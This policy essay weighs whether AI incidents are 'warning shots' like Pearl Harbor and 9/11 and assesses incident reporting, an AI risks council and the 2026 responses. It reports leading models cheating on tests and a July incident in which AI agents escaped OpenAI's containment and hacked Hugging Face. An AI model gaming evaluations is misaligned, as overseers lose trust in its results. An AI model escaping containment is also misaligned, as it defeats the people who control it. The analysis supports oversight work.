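Evidence of trouble is easy to find. CNAS cites METR's finding that at least one in six of the leading models' successes on its hardest tasks involved cheating. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, every leading model cheated or tried to. But a signal, in Roberta Wohlstetter's sense, points to an event that is really coming, and nobody yet knows which event that is. These incidents may one day look like the missing Japanese carriers, which were on their way to Pearl Harbor, or like the signs in 1941 that Japan would invade Siberia, which it never did. The July incident is strong evidence that AI agents can hack a company and that a leading developer can fail to contain them, but much weaker evidence about whether a terrorist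 could use AI to make a pathogen.

The list of AI warnings has one advantage over the lists from 1941 and 2001, because people are compiling it before they know the outcome. Hindsight bias has not affected which warnings are included, although people who already expect a disaster may have chosen them.

The second premise is the best supported. An OpenAI employee told *Time* that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, points out that companies are under more pressure to disclose an incident that harms outsiders than one that stays within their own systems. This is more like 2001, when different agencies held useful pieces of information, than 1941, when nobody in Washington could have located the carriers. But a president could have ordered the CIA to tell the FBI about Mihdhar's visa,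 while AI companies are competitors with trade secrets to protect. OpenAI also had nothing to share in the first week after the break-in because it had not noticed it.

The third premise is too strong. On June 25, almost a month before OpenAI's disclosure, Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill to require reports of AI incidents, and by then an executive order had set up some federal oversight of advanced models. The 1976 flu vaccinations also came before any pandemic. The record supports the weaker claim that governments make their largest changes after large harms, which is enough for Easterly's purposes.

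Neither attack supports the fourth premise, because the United States learned from both. The Navy won at Midway six months after Pearl Harbor. A cyberattack that cut off power or water for weeks would be terrible, but people could learn from that too. The premise applies mainly to an engineered pandemic, or to AI systems that people could no longer control or shut down. No such loss of control has ever happened, so the case for worrying about it has to come from evidence about AI rather than from history.

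The conclusion can stand without the fourth premise. By the threshold rule for warnings, a cheap precaution is worth taking against an unlikely loss. CNAS reports, for example, that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main group of experts on advanced AI, has about $10 million a year, and that three research organizations have proposed raising this to between $59 million and $100 million. The highest proposal would cost an extra $90 million. Suppose an AI-enabled attack would cost $33 billion, the New York Fed economists' lower estimate of the city's losses from September 11, and that the money would reduce the chance of one by a tenth. Then:

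Chance of attack needed per year = $90 million ÷ (0.1 × $33 billion) = 2.7 percent

If the money reduced the chance by only a hundredth, the threshold would be 27 percent. The size of the reduction is a guess, but the calculation shows that someone could support the spending without expecting a catastrophe.

Expensive precautions are harder to justify this way. If the possible loss is practically unlimited, the same reasoning justifies almost any measure, including measures that conflict. Fear of losing control of AI seems to justify slowing its development, while fear of a hostile country's AI seems to justify speeding it up. The committee's eleventh recommendation includes a mild form of both measures. The comparison with September 11 cannot show which fear should take priority.

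### How AI differs from the two attacks

Japan and al-Qaeda had each chosen targets and made a plan, which the right intelligence could have revealed. If an AI system escapes its developers' control, there may be no enemy and no chosen date. The nearest thing to tactical warning would be a worrying test result or a near miss, which might not indicate when or where anything worse would happen.

The attacks that Bobbitt described would still have an enemy behind them, but perhaps a much smaller one. Representative Josh Gottheimer said at the July hearing, according to his office, that the September 11 attacks had taken "years of planning, training camps, and dozens of people," and that AI was "collapsing all of that." If he is right, AI would weaken the method that has worked best against terrorism. Informants, undercover agents and public tips helped stop most of the domestic plots in Erik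 Dahl's collection, but someone working alone with an AI model has no accomplices who might talk. The company that runs the model might be the only one able to notice the plot.

The danger from AI is also a matter of public debate, whereas nearly all the warnings in the summer of 2001 were secret. On June 23, 2026, an international alliance of intelligence agencies publicly warned that AI models able to overwhelm the cyber defenses of governments and businesses were months away (Regan, 2026, *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years*). In August, more than 100 signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, published an open letter on the same threat (CBS News, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*).

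Ignorance of the general danger would be a poor excuse for inaction. Weariness or haste might be a bigger problem. The historian Niall Ferguson joked that when everyone starts talking about an issue, the probability of rational decisions usually falls to zero (Ferguson (2026), in *AIpocalypse Now*). Terrorism dominated American conversation in late 2001, and some of the decisions that followed support his point. However, the public debate about AI is mostly about strategic warning, and the companies still hold most of the detailed evidence about what particular models do.

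AI is also changing much faster than either earlier threat. Bin Laden approved the planes operation more than two years before it happened, and the government took more than three years after the attacks to create a national intelligence director. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that some experts now think superintelligent AI, which would surpass people at practically everything, could arrive as soon as 2027. Those forecasts may be wrong, but a reform that takes three years could easily be designed for systems nobody uses anymore. The speed also helps defenders, since the November outages happened because companies were closing security holes that AI had just found.

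Finally, the United States benefits from AI companies, whereas it wanted nothing from al-Qaeda. The companies are American, their products are useful, and the largest ones planned to spend more than $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. Holding back an industry of that size would cost a great deal, while putting two men on a watchlist in 2001 would have cost almost nothing.

### Objections to the comparison

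Sean Lawson argues that officials in the 1990s imagined too many exotic threats, and he thinks the comparison repeats their mistake. The dangers Bobbitt described in 2026, cyberattacks and biological terrorism, already preoccupied national security experts before September 11. Lawson had studied Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The cult also tried to use anthrax but failed, because turning a germ into a weapon is extremely difficult.

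Bergen's *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2026) supports this view with a history of what he calls hype. In May 2003 a militant Saudi cleric gave religious approval for using such weapons to kill large numbers of American civilians. No attack of that kind followed, so terrorists evidently lacked something other than permission. Bergen's subtitle also mentions "the possibility of a dystopian future," which is consistent with the earlier fears having been hype. If a lack of skill stopped Aum and al-Qaeda, a technology that supplies skill could make their record a poor guide. Lawson is right that the old warnings were premature, but this does not show that the new ones are premature too.

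Lawson's second complaint is that disaster stories serve the people who tell them. He describes a pattern in which experts treat a catastrophe as inevitable, assume the public will panic, and predict that Washington will act only afterward, unless fear of the scenario makes it act sooner. Journalists then treat the experts' worry as evidence of the threat. He thinks companies' exercises can work like marketing aimed at members of Congress.

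A company's interest in a warning is a good reason to look for other evidence, and here there is some. Hugging Face had nothing obvious to gain from being hacked, and the UK's AI Security Institute does not sell models. One of Lawson's own examples also counts against him, because it shows that a disaster story can improve a leader's understanding of a real danger. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, reached 100 million Americans, and President Ronald Reagan wrote in his diary that it had affected his thinking.

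Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and salvation diverts attention from data centers and military uses of AI while executives get rich. History gives this objection some support, since the government spent less on preparing for natural disasters as it turned to terrorism after September 11. But some precautions address both existing harms and possible catastrophes. For example, a system for reporting AI incidents could record a faulty military targeting tool as well as an escaped AI agent.

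In a 2002 paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), James Lewis, a specialist in technology and security, made a different objection to predictions of cyber catastrophe that applies equally well to AI. He argued that modern economies are sturdier than they look. Power failures, water outages and flight disruptions happen all the time, and operators know how to restore service. To do strategic damage, an attacker would have to hit many targets at once and keep them out of action.

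The November outages partly support this. They stranded passengers and left the insurer Allstate's website down for nearly a week, but the economy kept functioning. One reply is that AI may make it easier to hit many targets at once. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations said AI was helping people turn software flaws into working attacks faster and on a larger scale. The agents in the July incident carried out more than 17,000 actions before Hugging Face contained them. Lewis's argument is also no reason to worry less about pathogens, because a new disease would not be a routine failure.

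*The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) reports a similar view among cybersecurity experts, that developers can test AI models and largely control them with familiar security measures. The events of July complicate both sides' arguments. Isolating a dangerous program is a familiar measure, and better isolation might have contained the agents. But OpenAI failed to contain them even though it is among the world's most capable AI companies and had every reason to get this right.

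The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer the most complete alternative in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology." They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They argue that better models have little effect until companies build products with them and organizations change how they work, and that safety rules slow this further where mistakes are dangerous, as in hospitals, so they expect society to have time to adapt. They think a catastrophe caused by an AI system pursuing the wrong goals is much more speculative than other risks, and that governments should build resilience instead of trying to restrict access to models.

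Narayanan and Kapoor's account explains well why powerful models have not transformed every workplace, but the July incident did not depend on adoption. One of the models involved did damage before it had been released to customers. Criminals and spies can also adopt a tool without the committees and safety reviews that slow adoption in hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the incident was an ordinary security failure with modest effects. The two sides can agree on some policies without settling this, because Narayanan and Kapoor also favor early-warning systems and reports of harmful incidents. The main disagreement is about more burdensome measures, such as restricting models before they have caused serious harm.

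### What makes a warning shot useful

Some people who accept the danger hope that a limited disaster will persuade governments to act. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an immediate halt to work on the most advanced AI, is among those who doubt it. People who share this view have set out what a successful warning shot would need. It has to be reasonably likely to happen in the first place, and it should meet seven other conditions. The 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, which killed six people, is a useful comparison because the larger attack came eight years later:

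| Condition | What it requires | The 1993 bombing | The July 2026 incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timely | Enough time remains to respond | Yes | Unknown |
| Visceral | People feel the harm | Yes | Hardly |
| Sudden | The impact comes in a short period | Yes | Yes, though the public learned of it later |
| Unexpected | It changes what people think possible | Partly | Partly |
| Attributed | People blame the real source | Partly, since bin Laden's role in terrorism was still unclear | Yes |
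| Backlash | People want to restrain that source | Yes | Some |
| Response ready | A workable policy has effective advocates | Yes, criminal prosecution | Several proposals |

These conditions conflict. A larger disaster is more visceral, but it is also likely to come later, when less time remains. And the more often experts predict a cyberattack by AI, the less an attack will surprise anyone.

As a warning, the 1993 World Trade Center bombing met most of the listed conditions, but it did not prevent September 11. It worked for a while, making the New York authorities alert enough to stop another plot that summer. But the response that was ready was a criminal trial, and the trial's success led many people to underrate the threat. The conditions therefore do not ensure that a ready response is the right one.

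Skeptics about warning shots consider several kinds of AI disaster. An engineered pandemic would be visceral and sudden, but investigators might never prove that AI had helped to create it, just as scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from. Governments would also want to use AI to develop treatments, so a pandemic might increase support for the technology. A military shock could have the same effect, because a country that saw a rival win battles with AI would want more of it. Sputnik is a good precedent, since Congress responded by funding more rockets and scientists.

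People may simply get used to cyberattacks. *Behind the Curtain — AI 2027* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that AI's promoters and its fiercest critics both expect disruptions to become "a way of life." If attacks worsen gradually, no single one may stand out enough to become a focusing event. AI companies will also have a persuasive argument that the best defense against AI hackers is more AI.

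The record supports much of this pessimism. COVID-19 left the country with little new protection against pandemics. September 11 shows a different danger, because it led to an enormous response but part of that response was a war in Iraq. Still, doubts about warning shots alone don't justify MIRI's conclusion that governments should halt advanced AI development now, which also depends on how likely a catastrophe is and on the downsides of a halt. Someone who doubts that a shock would help has just as much reason to support smaller measures in advance.

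### What followed the July incident

The next five months are an early test of whether this warning shot worked. On September 29, leading AI companies and President Donald Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on December 3 that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. They are due to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027.

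California sued OpenAI on November 16. According to the *Los Angeles Times*, the state argues that the break-in was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards. Two weeks later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (getting AI systems to act as their developers intend).

| Response | Date | Binding? | Connection to the July incident |
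|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | September 29 | No | Possible, but hard to establish |
| California's lawsuit | November 16 | Only if the state wins or OpenAI settles | Direct |
| Anthropic's delay | November 30 | No | None, according to Amodei |

The accord came ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act, which was binding, less than seven weeks after September 11. Even a voluntary accord is a fairly strong response to an incident that did so little harm. But the anniversary essays, the intelligence agencies' warning in June and the companies' own open letter also came before the accord, so the incident may not have done much to bring it about.

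If a court decides in the lawsuit what OpenAI should have foreseen, it will already know what happened, like the investigators who judged Admiral Kimmel. Fischhoff's experiments suggest that telling the judge or jury to ignore the outcome will not help much. A lawsuit can still bring out documents that a company would not publish voluntarily, but other companies may learn from it to say as little as possible about their own incidents.

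Of the three, Anthropic's delay is the clearest exception to the rule that institutions act only after harm. Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. Ferguson quotes what he had written in September: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." The company could also decide for itself how large a precaution to take. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

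### The proposed preparations

The record most strongly supports agreeing on responses in advance, as Wohlstetter advised. Two failures show the value of this advice. Martin and Bellinger had proposed readying fighters after any submarine attack, but nobody had made this a standing order before the *Ward* sank a submarine. After the 1998 Learjet exercise, officials likewise still had no procedure for getting the president's orders to pilots.

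For AI, a similar rule might require a company to stop the test, save the records and tell the government within a day if a model gets out of an isolated test. The employee who noticed would not have to argue that a catastrophe was coming. The rule would have to be easy enough to follow after a harmless escape, or the company would be tempted to define escapes narrowly. It would also help only with incidents that someone had anticipated and the company could detect.

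The case for mandatory incident reporting is nearly as good. CNAS wants reports to cover models that companies use only internally and how well companies monitor them. In early 2026, these models were about two months ahead of public ones. CNAS also suggests extending a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information to AI risks. Near misses are better evidence than a quiet period, and complete reports would show how often alarming behavior leads to nothing, which most lists of ignored warnings leave out.

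But a report is useless if no one in charge reads it in time, as happened with the Phoenix memo. Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026), a commentary, argues that the government should be rebuilding its expertise. Britain's AI Security Institute has a budget of roughly $88 million a year, almost nine times CAISI's. Companies would also need some assurance that an honest report would not immediately be used as evidence against them. American aviation has offered pilots this kind of protection since the 1970s, with exceptions for crimes and accidents.

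Easterly proposes an AI risks council, where technical leaders from the AI companies would meet weekly with senior intelligence and security officials. They would ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation for recent incidents is, and what to do if it is true. Their classified assessment would include evidence for and against each scenario and would go to one White House official with the power to order tests, call an emergency response or alert the president. Easterly says this would need no new agency or law. A similar group at her old agency showed that competing companies would cooperate on security.

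Putting one person in charge would address the fault that the 9/11 Commission found in the work done in 2001, which was split among many officials. The evidence for frequent meetings is weaker, since the daily meetings before the millennium did not lead to Ressam's arrest, the main success of that period. A council that looks for the most dangerous explanation every week will produce many false alarms, and its members may tend to believe whichever story they have just discussed. The list of evidence against each scenario would help with that, especially if someone kept a record of how past scenarios had turned out. The companies' leaders would have an interest in which dangers the council took seriously, so it should include experts who do not work for them.

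Company exercises have the least support, at least in the form journalists have described. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that AI companies were rehearsing for the aftermath of a catastrophe. According to the passage that Political Wire quotes in *AI Companies Plot ‘Day After’ Scenarios for Public Revolt* (2026), executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and elsewhere expected a large event, most likely a cyberattack that would cut off banking, the internet or even power and water. Lawson adds that they expected it within 6 to 12 months and were "racing to educate members of Congress."

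An exercise about public anger may help a company survive a disaster without making the disaster less likely. Exercises have been most useful when they tested real systems or habits and someone then acted on what had failed, as the military did after the NSA team's 1997 break-in. An AI company could similarly have outsiders try to get a model out of its test environment, time how long its staff took to notice, and publish the result.
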